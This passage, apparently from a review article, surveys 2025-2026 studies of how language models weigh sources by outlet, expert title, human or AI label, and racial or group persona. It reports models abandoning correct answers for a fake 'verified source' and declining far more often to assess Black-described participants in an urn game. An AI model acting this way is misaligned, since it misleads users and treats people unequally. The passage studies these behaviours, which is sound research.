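These were old models by the standards of late 2026, but the newer ones among them showed little improvement in source discernment. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 0.032, barely above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.026. The two differed far more in *truth discernment*, the correlation between the size of the shift and how much closer the new figure was to the truth than the model's first answer. GPT-5 scored 0.22 on this measure and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.04. Across matched pairs of models, larger and newer ones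 generally did better at truth discernment but no better at source discernment.

The result may have arisen because the prompt gave no evidence, beyond the user's statement, that the site had made the claim. To test this, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini that a web search had verified the attribution, or showed them the claim as a retrieved snippet. Neither change made a significant difference.

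Two features of the design make the low scores harder to interpret. The ratings measure a site's reliability as a news outlet, which may be a poor guide to its reliability on trivia or development statistics. The experimenters also assigned true and false figures to sites independently of their reliability, so trusting the better sites more would not have made the models' answers more accurate. The models could not have known that, and outside the experiment a reliable outlet's name would still have been a fair reason to move further towards its figure. But a model that noticed a figure was three times too high had good reason to resist it whatever the source, and such cases pull the correlation towards zero.

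### Misjudging an outlet and ignoring one's own judgement

A model can fail this test because it doesn't know which sites are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't use the knowledge. The prompt mentioned earlier separates these two causes. It made the models rate each site first and told them to move further for more reliable sites.

| With the rating prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The models' ratings and the outside ratings | 0.41 |
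| Belief shifts and the models' own ratings | 0.46 |
| Belief shifts and the outside ratings | 0.089 |

A rough calculation suggests that repairing either fault could raise the models' source discernment well above 0.089. It would have been about 0.46 if they had judged every site perfectly but used those judgements no better than before, and about 0.41 if they had followed their own imperfect ratings perfectly.

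The 0.46 probably overstates how much models rely on their ratings, since the prompt told them to write down a rating and use it. Without such a prompt, a model might not use its assessment of the site at all. When testing a model, it is therefore useful to collect its ratings as well as its shifts. A model that accepts a fringe site's claims needs better information about sites if it rates the site highly, or help applying its rating if it rates the site poorly.

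### Inside vision-language models

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked for where in a model an outlet's reputation affects the answer. They gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, screenshots of news articles that differed only in the masthead, the publisher's name at the top of the page. They then asked the models whether this was a "credible, trustworthy news source" and compared their scores for "Yes" and "No".

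In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, changing the masthead from the *National Enquirer* to *The New York Times* raised the probability of "Yes", relative to "No", from about 1% to 99.8%. The model's ordering of eight outlets had a rank correlation of 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses publishers. Because there were so few outlets, the plausible range is wide, from 0.26 to 1. The logos alone, without readable names, produced a similar ordering.

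This result measures something different from the 0.03 in the previous experiment, although it looks much better. Liao and Cao asked the model to judge the outlet itself, while Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how much the outlet's name changed the model's answer about another subject.

The wording of the question also affects Liao and Cao's claim that the masthead overrides the evidence. They wrote two versions of each article, one with named sources and public records and one with anonymous sources and sensational language. The masthead affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about 1.8 times as strongly as the quality of the sourcing, and it outweighed sourcing in five of the seven models they tested. But the question was whether this is a trustworthy news source, which is partly about the publisher, so the masthead deserves considerable weight. When Qwen was asked instead whether the article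 cited specific sources, it followed the text and almost ignored the masthead.

To find where in the model the masthead takes effect, Liao and Cao used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, on an article with the *Daily Mail* masthead and copied its state at one layer. They then inserted that state at the same layer while the model processed the same article with the *National Enquirer* masthead. If the answer moved towards the one for the *Daily Mail*, that layer's state carried information about the outlet's credibility.

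Copying the state from early layers had almost no effect. Copying it at layer 19 closed 37% of the gap between the two answers, and the effect kept growing through the later layers. Liao and Cao conclude that the credibility judgement forms at layers 19 to 21. They found the same relative depth, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, in InternVL3-8B, a model from another family.

The result doesn't show where the model stores an outlet's reputation. Liao and Cao copied only the state at the last position in the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. The model might retrieve the reputation earlier, at the part of the image that contains the masthead, and pass it to the last position around layer 19.

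They also identified a pattern of activity at layer 20 that corresponded to low credibility. Adding it while the model processed a *New York Times* page made the model less likely to call the source credible. The same pattern shifted the model's judgements of seven outlets not used to find it, including NPR and InfoWars, though only 61% as strongly. So the model relies at least partly on a general representation of credibility that is shared across publishers.

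## Testing expert titles and human or AI labels

A title such as "board-certified physician" identifies only the kind of source, as an invented agency's name does. But titles come in ranks, so a tester can raise a source's standing one step at a time without changing the rest of the prompt.

### From student to professor

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested expert titles using exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". The person was a third party, not the user, whose own education can also act as a cue. Each field had four ranks, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Each person endorsed the right answer in one version of the prompt and a wrong answer in another.

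The 11 open-weight models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, scored 54.3% on MedQA's medical questions when nobody endorsed an answer. The table shows changes from that score. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, so a drop means the model became more confident.

| Who endorses the answer | Accuracy, right answer endorsed | Accuracy, wrong answer endorsed | Entropy, wrong answer endorsed |
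|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points | +0.131 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points | +0.110 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points | −0.261 |

The model became less confident after a wrong answer from a student or resident, but more confident after one from a physician. After physicians' wrong answers, it kept its original choice on only 39% of questions. Mammen and colleagues consider such confident errors a safety problem. These errors are also hard to avoid, because a model that treats physicians as reliable will gain confidence from their answers even when they are wrong.

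The top row is harder to defend, because the model did worse when a first-year student endorsed the *right* answer. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so an endorsement from anyone who does better than that should make an answer more likely, even if only slightly. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B also lost 8 to 9 points in this condition. All three models seem to have treated the student's choice as a reason to pick another answer.

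Qwen-2.5-14B fits the pattern less neatly. Its accuracy on MedQA rose by 18.1 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, and fell only when a physician did, by 6.3 points. Adding a line with an endorsement may have helped this model whatever the line said. These changes are measured against the plain question, which had no such line, so they mix the effect of having a hint with the effect of the title. Comparing one title with another avoids this problem, and in that comparison Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy was steadily lower the more senior the endorser was.

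### Whether reasoning protects the model

Four of the 11 were reasoning models, which normally write out their working before answering. Mammen and colleagues found them about as susceptible as the rest. Phi-4-Reasoning, which had the highest MedQA score without a hint (69.5%), lost 37.9 points when a physician endorsed a wrong answer.

However, the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters, so these models couldn't reason before answering. Two of the four scored only 26% and 28% on MedQA without a hint, barely better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that training a model to reason doesn't remove the effect of a title, but it doesn't show how a title affects a model that reasons through the question first.

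The same limitation may explain why models changed their answers most often in mathematics, supposedly the most objective of the fields. Without writing out any working, they scored between 18% and 36% on the algebra questions, so few of their original answers were correct.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tried step-by-step reasoning on medical questions and found that it only partly undid the damage from misleading endorsements. They tested three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B), so their results don't show how much it would help a strong one.

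Some much stronger models do defer to a claim of authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20, Gemini-3.1-Pro and five open-weight models on trivia questions with free-form rather than multiple-choice answers. They added a note to the questions each model had answered correctly, attributing a different answer to "the verified source". Seven of the eight models switched to the wrong answer on 45% to 88% of these questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers, so a capable model need not have this weakness. In the open-weight models, a hedged suggestion caused the fewest switches and the "verified" note the most.

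We can't tell from a model's explanation whether an expert title affected its answer. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mentioned authority in 8.3% of its answers, while signs of prestige flipped its recommendation in 22.4% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned authority about twice as often (17.5%), but its recommendations flipped at nearly the same rate (24.8%).

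Not every mark of rank has an effect. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and tested seven models. Adding a citation, even a real one, raised the rate of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The venue's prestige and the authors' apparent background made almost no difference, though race or gender may matter more when combined with a job title.

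### Experts, friends and other AIs

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared human experts with other language models as sources of answers. They put yes-or-no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The prompt added that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or language models had all given the same answer. Each group's answer was right half the time.

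When a group of nine was wrong, the models followed it this often:

| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| About a passage in the prompt | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Needing several steps of reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same influence as nine language models, so the difference came from the word "expert" rather than from the group being human.

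Nine experts who agree would normally be strong evidence, and the models could not have known that these experts were right only half the time. Bajaj and Tiganj still call it harmful to follow a group that is wrong. In Llama's answer probabilities on the passage questions, nine wrong experts multiplied the odds on their answer by about 2,900. If the experts err independently, each one multiplied the odds by about 2.4 (the ninth root of 2,900), which is appropriate for a source that is right 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for each language model and 56% for each friend. None of these figures looks excessive, and their order is sensible.

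In a second experiment, models saw opposite answers from a human and a language model, one of which matched the answer they had already given. When the human was described as an expert, 91% of the models' changes of answer on the passage questions were toward the expert's side, as were 95% on the reasoning questions and 81% on the moral ones. When the human was described as a friend, only 28% to 40% of changes were toward the friend's side, and the rest were toward the AI's.

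These percentages make the effect seem larger than it was, because the models rarely changed their answers. Each question ran once with the human right and once with the human wrong, so the human contradicted the deciding model in half the trials. Given that split, the reported rates imply that, on the passage questions, the models gave up their answer about 13% of the time when the expert contradicted them and 1% when the language model did. When a friend replaced the expert, the rates were 3% for the friend and 5% for the language model.

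A single expert still had a large effect on Llama. When an expert gave a wrong answer and a language model disagreed, Llama's odds on the expert's answer rose by a factor of about 20. Even if the language model's answer had no effect, only an expert who is right 95% of the time would justify that increase, not one who is right 71% of the time. Llama either trusts a lone expert too much or treats nine experts as if they make many of the same mistakes.

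### The same text under a human or AI label

A text can also be labeled as written by a human or by an AI. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 150 health questions, each with one answer by a human professional and one by GPT-4o. They showed each answer under both labels, "Human Authored" and "AI-Generated", and asked for trust ratings on a five-point scale.

Forty people rated the answers 3.80 on average under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. All eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also rated the answers higher under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

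Yet both the people and the models gave higher trust ratings to the answers GPT-4o had written, whichever label these carried. For the people, this difference (3.85 against 3.62) was larger than the effect of the label. The models therefore trusted an answer less when it was labelled "AI-generated", but more when an AI had written it. If their response to the label reflected an accurate estimate of how good AI answers are, the two effects should point the same way. However, the ratings measured only trust, and nobody scored the answers for medical accuracy, so GPT-4o's answers may have been more convincing without being more correct.

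Sun and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt contributes to the model's next step. Per token (a word or piece of a word), the models gave more attention to the label than to the answer, and more to "Human" than to "AI". This is weak evidence that the models relied on the label, because a meaningless placeholder in the same position received the most attention.

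Labels have similar effects on judgements of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 models chose between literary passages by humans and by AI. They chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were truthful and 64.1% when it was labelled as human-written. The pattern persisted when the experimenters changed the AI label to "written by an award-winning AI". *The Silent Judge* (2025) swapped source labels between two responses and found that GPT-4o favoured experts over humans, humans over language models, and language models over an unknown source. Swapping "human" and "LLM" changed its verdicts by 4 percentage points for explanations and 16 for creative writing.

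In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that human and AI labels barely affected models' ratings of news comments but did affect people's. They asked 505 people, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the comments' logic. Half the comments contained a fallacy. The labels attributed each comment to a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. People gave the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled "human" and 2.53 when they were labelled "AI".

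Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results, but the difference in tasks probably can. A model can spot a fallacy from the comment alone, but to decide how far to trust medical advice, it has to rely partly on who is giving it. The health raters were also judging trustworthiness, which draws attention to the author, just as asking about a "trustworthy news source" drew attention to the outlet's name.

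Results on AI labels also go out of date quickly. In mid-2024, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) asked eight models how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model favoured the human, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100. When the researchers repeated the test in January 2026 with models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families, the average gap had almost disappeared, and the models more often rated the algorithm higher.

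### Titles that fit the claim

The experts in the studies above spoke about their own subject or about general knowledge. The first of Guan's three studies, mentioned earlier for the effect of giving the deciding model a persona, tested what happens when experts speak outside their subject.

The New Age statements came from a survey in 24 countries. One included the phrase "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". In Guan's sample of 301 participants, people rated the statements 0.64 points more credible when they were attributed to the physicist than when they were attributed to the spiritual leader. The six models were each tested with and without a participant's persona, giving 12 sets of results. In ten, the models rated the statements more credible when they were attributed to the spiritual leader. In the other two, the sources tied.

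To test whether language models simply favor spiritual leaders over scientists, Guan kept the sentence structures and replaced the New Age terms with words from physics, such as "entropy" and "decoherence". The new statements were just as empty, but the scientist now led in ten of the 12 sets. In the other two, where the models answered as themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a tie and Llama-3.3-70B gave the spiritual leader a small lead.

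The models matched the speaker's role to the wording of the claim. When the wording changed, the gap between the two speakers moved towards the physicist in all 12 sets, and in eight of them the favoured speaker switched from the spiritual leader to the physicist. A model that deferred to science in general, or to spiritual leaders, would have favoured the same speaker on both kinds of statement.

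They did this mainly by lowering the ratings of the speaker who didn't fit the statement. With physics wording, the spiritual leader's ratings fell by 0.40 to 4.60 points, while the scientist's never rose by more than 0.89. On the original statements, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, answering as themselves, gave the scientist the lowest possible rating every time.

Some matching of this kind makes sense, because a physicist has no special knowledge of faith. But expertise can't justify it when the sentence is meaningless. The models may have rated how natural the words sounded coming from that speaker rather than whether to believe them. A tester could separate the two by also asking the models how likely the speaker is to have said the sentence.

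Even with so few statements, Guan's results show a risk in testing a title on only one subject. A tester who used only the New Age statements would conclude that models distrust scientists, but would conclude that models defer to scientists after using only the physics version.

### Titles against evidence

Sources often describe their evidence. How much an expert title should matter then depends on what it adds to the description. If an anonymous commenter reports a large clinical trial, we may doubt that the trial exists, and hearing about it from a professor instead can reduce that doubt. But a small study with no control group proves little even if it is reported accurately, so the professor's title should make little difference.

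In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied both the source of a counter-claim and the evidence it cited. They asked four models for their views on 12 health claims, then presented each model with a counter-claim from an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology or the World Health Organization (WHO). Each source cited one of four kinds of evidence, from an uncontrolled pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial with 8,200, giving 16 combinations of source and evidence per claim.

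We can't tell from their main measure, Trust Elasticity, whether titles mattered. It is the number of points a model moved towards the counter-claim on a seven-point scale, divided by the source's rank (1 to 4) times the evidence's rank (1 to 4). A model that ignored both source and evidence might move two points in all 16 combinations. It would score 2 / (1 × 1) = 2 for the Reddit user with the pilot study but 2 / (4 × 4) = 0.125 for the WHO with the trial, so it would seem to distrust the WHO.

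A more useful measure in the appendix counts how often the professor or the WHO moved the model further than the Reddit user or the dietitian did, using only the two weaker kinds of evidence. Averaged over the 12 claims, this happened in 75% of comparisons for GPT-4o, 46% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40% for Grok-3 and 34% for Llama-3.3-70B. Ties count as no effect, so the figures below 50% don't mean that the lower-ranked sources were more persuasive. A title appears to have made up for poor evidence with GPT-4o, and less consistently with the other three. However, each model wrote its own counter-claims, so some may have faced more persuasive ones than others.

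Titles had some influence even on plainly false claims, such as that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA. When the WHO was the source, the models moved one to two points towards such claims, averaged over all four kinds of evidence. It would have been better to infer that the WHO had not made these claims, since the prompt gave no evidence that it had and their absurdity was a good reason to doubt it.

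### When a title is a good enough reason

When a doctor reports what a scan showed, a model is like Goldman's layperson. It can't see the scan, so the doctor's title may be the best evidence it has, and ignoring the title would lead to more mistakes.

The MedQA results allow a rough test of this argument. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B scored 92.4% when a physician endorsed the right answer, 18.7% when a physician endorsed a wrong one and 54.3% with no endorsement. If physicians are right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are no more common on the questions the model would have got right alone, its expected score with a physician's advice is

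92.4*p* + 18.7(1 − *p*)

This exceeds 54.3 when *p* is above 48%. For Phi-4-Reasoning, which started with higher accuracy, physicians have to be right 57% of the time. Advice from physicians who were right 80% of the time would raise the two models' scores to about 78% and 85%. So even this very strong deference would help both models if the physicians were reasonably good. The first-year student's endorsements lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy whether they were right or wrong, so they would not have helped it however accurate the student was.

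The argument from ignorance should apply less when the model can check the claim, but the evidence for this is mixed. The label made little difference to ratings of logic, which a model can judge from the text. But in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, having the relevant passage in the prompt did little to stop models from following wrong experts. When nine experts were wrong, the models followed them on 36.5% of the passage questions and 39.0% of the reasoning questions, which came without a passage. The models had scored about 90% or more on both kinds of question when they answered alone. Kumar and Chopra's models abandoned trivia answers they had already got right. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but guessing is unlikely to explain switch rates of up to 88%.

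A title in a prompt is also just text that anyone can write. Suppose half of the people who call themselves physicians are impostors who guess among four options. If the real physicians are right 80% of the time, the whole group is right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 25% = 52.5% of the time. At that accuracy, Phi-4-Reasoning would do better to ignore the title, while the weaker DeepSeek model would still gain slightly from following it. So a title that a medical register has confirmed deserves much more weight than the same title on a web page or in a tool's profile. The word "verified" in Kumar and Chopra's note has the same weakness, because it appeared without any indication of who had done the verifying.

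## Testing labels of race, gender, group and personality

A person's race, unlike their job title, is no evidence of whether they will truthfully report the colour of a chip they have just drawn. If two sources give the same report in the same circumstances and differ only in race or gender, the deciding model should trust them equally. These labels are therefore the clearest test of bias, because the tester doesn't have to know how much trust the sources deserve.

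### A report about an urn

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) built a game that meets this condition. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The prompt gives the deciding model both mixtures and the colour of a chip from one urn, but not which urn it came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The report is true 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't include this figure. The model rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1, then gives the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

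Only the description of the participant varied. The 22 versions included "another participant", "another participant, who is left-handed", "a Black participant" and "a Black male professor". The researchers tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, four of them at both low and high reasoning effort, for a total of ten configurations. They tested each configuration 30 times with each description.

Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and 30% of those in the blue urn, and the model starts at 50%. If it gives the participant a reliability of *q*, a report of "red" should raise the probability of the red urn to

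0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*)

That is 62% for a reliability of 0.8, 54% for 0.6, and 50% for 0.5, which is where the model started. The report therefore gets less weight at a rating of 0.6 than at 0.8, and none at 0.5.

The models gave many ratings of exactly 0.5, but in every configuration at most 1.4% of ratings fell between 0.5 and 0.6. Arnold and colleagues therefore treat a rating of 0.5 as a separate decision not to assess the participant. Their prompt had described 0.5 as "no information", which might have encouraged that answer. When they removed the phrase and ran the game again, the model declined less often, but it still declined to assess 27% of participants described as Black and 3% of those described as white.

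The table shows both decisions for six of the configurations, with 150 sessions for each race. The last column gives the difference in average rating when declined sessions count as 0.5.

| Configuration | Declined (Black / white) | Rating when assessed (Black / white) | Average over all sessions, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
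| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% / 13% | 0.84 / 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.055 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

### Why ratings alone can miss exclusion

Luna at high effort discarded reports from Black-described participants five times as often, but rated those participants slightly higher when it assessed them. If a study dropped the declined sessions as non-answers, Luna would appear to slightly favour Black sources.

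Averaging over all sessions helps, but it mixes the two decisions. If a model declines a share π of the time and otherwise gives an average rating of *d*, its overall average is

(1 − π)*d* + 0.5π

For Luna at high effort, this gives 0.69 for Black-described participants and 0.78 for white-described ones, so the average shows a disadvantage here, but it can also miss one. Luna declined the Black male professor in 27% of sessions and the white one in 10%, yet both averaged 0.77. These figures imply ratings of about 0.87 and 0.80 when Luna did assess them, so the Black professor's higher ratings offset his more frequent exclusions. With only 30 sessions per professor, this example is better evidence that such offsetting can happen than of how often it does.

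*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) describes what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a hearer to give their word less credibility than it deserves. Luna also gives speakers too little credibility, but without the low opinion of them that usually causes it. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to training meant to prevent discrimination. They argue that the model avoids judging a person by race by making no judgement of them at all. In one session, Luna wrote that it would not adjust for the Black professor's race, gender or profession, and then rated him 0.5. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared finished models, so it can't show which part of their training was responsible.

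Searching a model's explanations for mentions of race would miss many of these exclusions. Luna at high effort declined "an Indigenous participant" 67% of the time, more than for any other single word for race or nationality, but mentioned identity in only 3% of its justifications, compared with 65% for "Black". In Spanish, the OpenAI models never cited identity when they declined a participant described as *negro*, but cited it in 70% of declines for *afrodescendiente*.

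The exclusion was not universal. Terra declined white-described participants more often, and Opus never declined anyone. Haiku and Sonnet showed no significant racial difference in the table's comparison, although Haiku declined "a Black participant" 90% of the time and "a white participant" 70% of the time when the description contained nothing else. With Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked 66% of sessions with Black-described participants and 41% of those with white-described ones before the model could answer.

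Irrelevant descriptions such as "left-handed" also raised the decline rate, so a fair test compares "a Black participant" with "a white participant" rather than with "another participant".

Two instructions that a developer might try first made things worse by increasing declines. A warning that the participant's reports "are not always accurate" barely lowered the ratings from Luna at low effort, from 0.83 to 0.77, but it raised declines from 34% to 72% for Black-described participants and from 13% to 37% for white-described ones. Telling the model to treat the description as irrelevant made it decline 63% to 93% of participants in every group. Evidence worked better than these instructions in a longer version of the game, which scored the model's ratings over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in ratings was below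 0.02 in four of five configurations.

### How often a model changes its answer

The urn game uses a rating, whereas *From Single to Societal* counted how often a model revised its answer when its partner had different personas. The researchers prepared the opening answers in advance and showed the same text under every persona, so in a single round the persona could not change what the partner wrote. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind today's models.

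On graduate-level science questions, the gap between the most and least persuasive gender personas was only 1.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.6 for DeepSeek-V3, but 10.8 for Gemini. The gaps between racial personas ranged from 2.4 to 8.5 points on these questions, and from 9.6 to 12.9 points when the partner argued about a debatable claim. The table shows how often each model changed its stance on such claims.

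| Partner's persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |
| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |

Most of the gap between the white and Black personas is extra trust in the Black persona, although the paper describes this pattern as lower trust in advantaged groups. Compared with no persona, the Black persona did 6.7 to 9.6 points better, while the white persona did only 1.5 to 3.7 points worse.

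Some of that extra trust may be defensible. The researchers removed claims explicitly about race or gender but kept social and political ones, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. A speaker's background could be relevant to some of these, but not to a question in physics or chemistry, so the gaps on the science questions are better evidence of bias, even though most of them are smaller.

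The white persona was the least persuasive racial persona for all three models on both tasks. Gender had a less consistent effect. The male persona was the least persuasive gender persona in four of the six combinations of model and task, but on science questions DeepSeek-V3 followed it most often, 2.6 points more than the female persona.

### Favouring one's own group

In those experiments, the deciding model had no persona. When the researchers gave both agents personas, the deciding model usually changed its position more often for a partner with the same persona. Gemini changed its position in 46.0% of debates with a partner assigned the same race, compared with 33.7% across all pairings. On the science questions, the effect of sharing a race ranged from a 5.7-point increase in DeepSeek-V3 to a 2.5-point decrease in Gemini.

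*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this favouritism can override a correct answer. It gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B personas from a large collection of fictional Americans. For each persona, a language model wrote others at six levels of similarity, from "completely unrelated" to "almost same". The model being tested answered a question alone, then answered again after seeing conflicting answers from a similar and a dissimilar peer. For a software engineer, these peers might be a data scientist and an artist.

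The cleanest comparison swaps which peer is right. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o with the most widely separated peers scored 87.0% when the similar peer had the right answer and 58.0% when the dissimilar one did. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 86.1% and 49.8%. DeepSeek-V3 did not benefit from a correct dissimilar peer, scoring 60.2% in that case and 61.5% when both peers were wrong.

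The effect almost vanished with the least separated peers. GPT-4o did 1 point better when the similar peer was right, and Qwen did 4.7 points worse. The effect also reversed slightly in some of the other tests when the gap between peers was narrow.

Favouritism was weaker when the model saw only one peer's answer. Lei and colleagues presented the same wrong answer from either a similar or a dissimilar persona, and the models adopted it 2.0 to 11.6 points more often from the similar one. These figures don't separate the levels of similarity, so we can't compare them directly with the 29-point gap for GPT-4o. But a choice between two peers can turn a slight preference into a large difference in how often each is picked, as in the Nairobi case.

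Hiding the peers' personas brought the favouritism close to zero, so the descriptions caused it, but it is less certain that their similarity to the deciding model's persona did. The personas include occupations, and a language model asked to invent someone "completely unrelated" to an accountant may describe a person who sounds less knowledgeable. A better control would keep the two peers and give the deciding model the opposite persona. Its preference should then switch to the other peer if it favours its own group, but stay the same if it favours whoever sounds more expert.

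GPT-4o also showed more favouritism in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects). Lei and colleagues interpret this as the model relying on identity when a question is hard. But they measured favouritism only on questions the model had first answered correctly, and in hard subjects a larger share of those answers will be lucky guesses. A model that is guessing has good reason to listen to its peers, but that doesn't explain why it would prefer similar peers.

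An instruction to ignore identity worked better here than in the urn game, and reduced GPT-4o's favouritism more than two longer procedures did. It may have worked better than in the urn game because a model that ignores the description can still work out the answer to an exam question, but can't inspect a chip that only the participant has seen.

### Choosing a partner by personality

Personality descriptions are a less clear test of bias than racial labels because they give some information about how an agent works. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate personality from ability by telling the deciding model that all candidates had the same capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost. The model then chose one of six partners for a task. Five had one strong trait each (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism), and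 the sixth had a balanced personality. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

In 150 trials in which the deciding model had no persona, it chose the conscientious partner 68.7% of the time, the open one 22.0% and the neurotic one 9.3%. It never chose the other three. The model chose the open partner for every creative task and the conscientious one for 96.7% of the planning tasks. It chose the neurotic partner mostly for analytical tasks, citing that partner's habit of double-checking.

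Wang and colleagues consider this a poor match for the evidence on human teams, in which agreeableness goes with slightly better performance (a correlation of 0.24 in a 2006 meta-analysis and 0.08 in one from 2024). But the candidates were AI agents, so evidence about human teams is weak grounds for calling the choices wrong. The profiles also gave the model reasons beyond the trait names. The conscientious candidate "reliably finishes what it starts", while the agreeable one was "reluctant to voice disagreement even when it might be useful". These phrases describe the quality of the candidates' work, even though the prompt described them as equally capable.

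In 225 trials, a model with a personality of its own chose a partner with the same personality 11.1% of the time, less than the 16.7% that random choice would give. The researchers had expected the model to prefer a similar partner.

Random choice is too low a baseline, however. If personas had not changed the model's choices, it would have picked its own type in 20% of these trials, or 45 times, but it did so only 25 times. Conscientious models account for 18 of this 20-trial difference. They picked a conscientious partner in only 28.9% of trials, often choosing an open or neurotic one to supply what they lacked. The extraverted and agreeable models never chose their own type, but the model without a persona never chose those types either, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of similarity.

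This result is compatible with *Truth or Tribe* because the two experiments tested different choices, whose answer to believe and whose help to seek. A partner with different strengths may be more useful even if a similar one would be more persuasive. The experiments also used different models, and since this one tested only Haiku, we don't know whether stronger models would make the same choices.

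### Which biases recur

The most common pattern is a modest advantage for sources from disadvantaged groups once the model engages with what the source says. It appears in the ratings by Luna and Opus, and in how often all three older models changed their positions. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) found the same pattern using names instead of explicit labels. GPT-4o mini and six small open-weight models chose among five invented doctors. They chose doctors with female names 2.5 percentage points more often than those with male names, and doctors with Black, Hispanic and South Asian names 1.3 to 2.9 points more often than those with white names. Raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 had a much larger effect, 31.4 points, so names mattered mainly between otherwise similar doctors. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of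 the reasons they gave.

Exclusion can be much larger, but which group is excluded more depends on the model and the task. According to *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), models refused jokes from speakers with privileged identities up to 67.5% more often than the same jokes from marginalised speakers. Luna, by contrast, excluded privileged speakers less than marginalised ones.

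Results are more mixed when models decide whether to trust a person with money or a child. Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by language models with those of about a thousand people. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes scenarios that included lending to a small business owner and choosing a babysitter. Both people and models favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-intentioned, but the models weighed these traits more separately. Models often treated older people better, but sometimes worse. Religion mattered most in decisions about money, and gender mattered only in some models and scenarios. These decisions are also a less strict test than the urn game, because a borrower's age may indicate something about their experience or income.

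### What a name can signal

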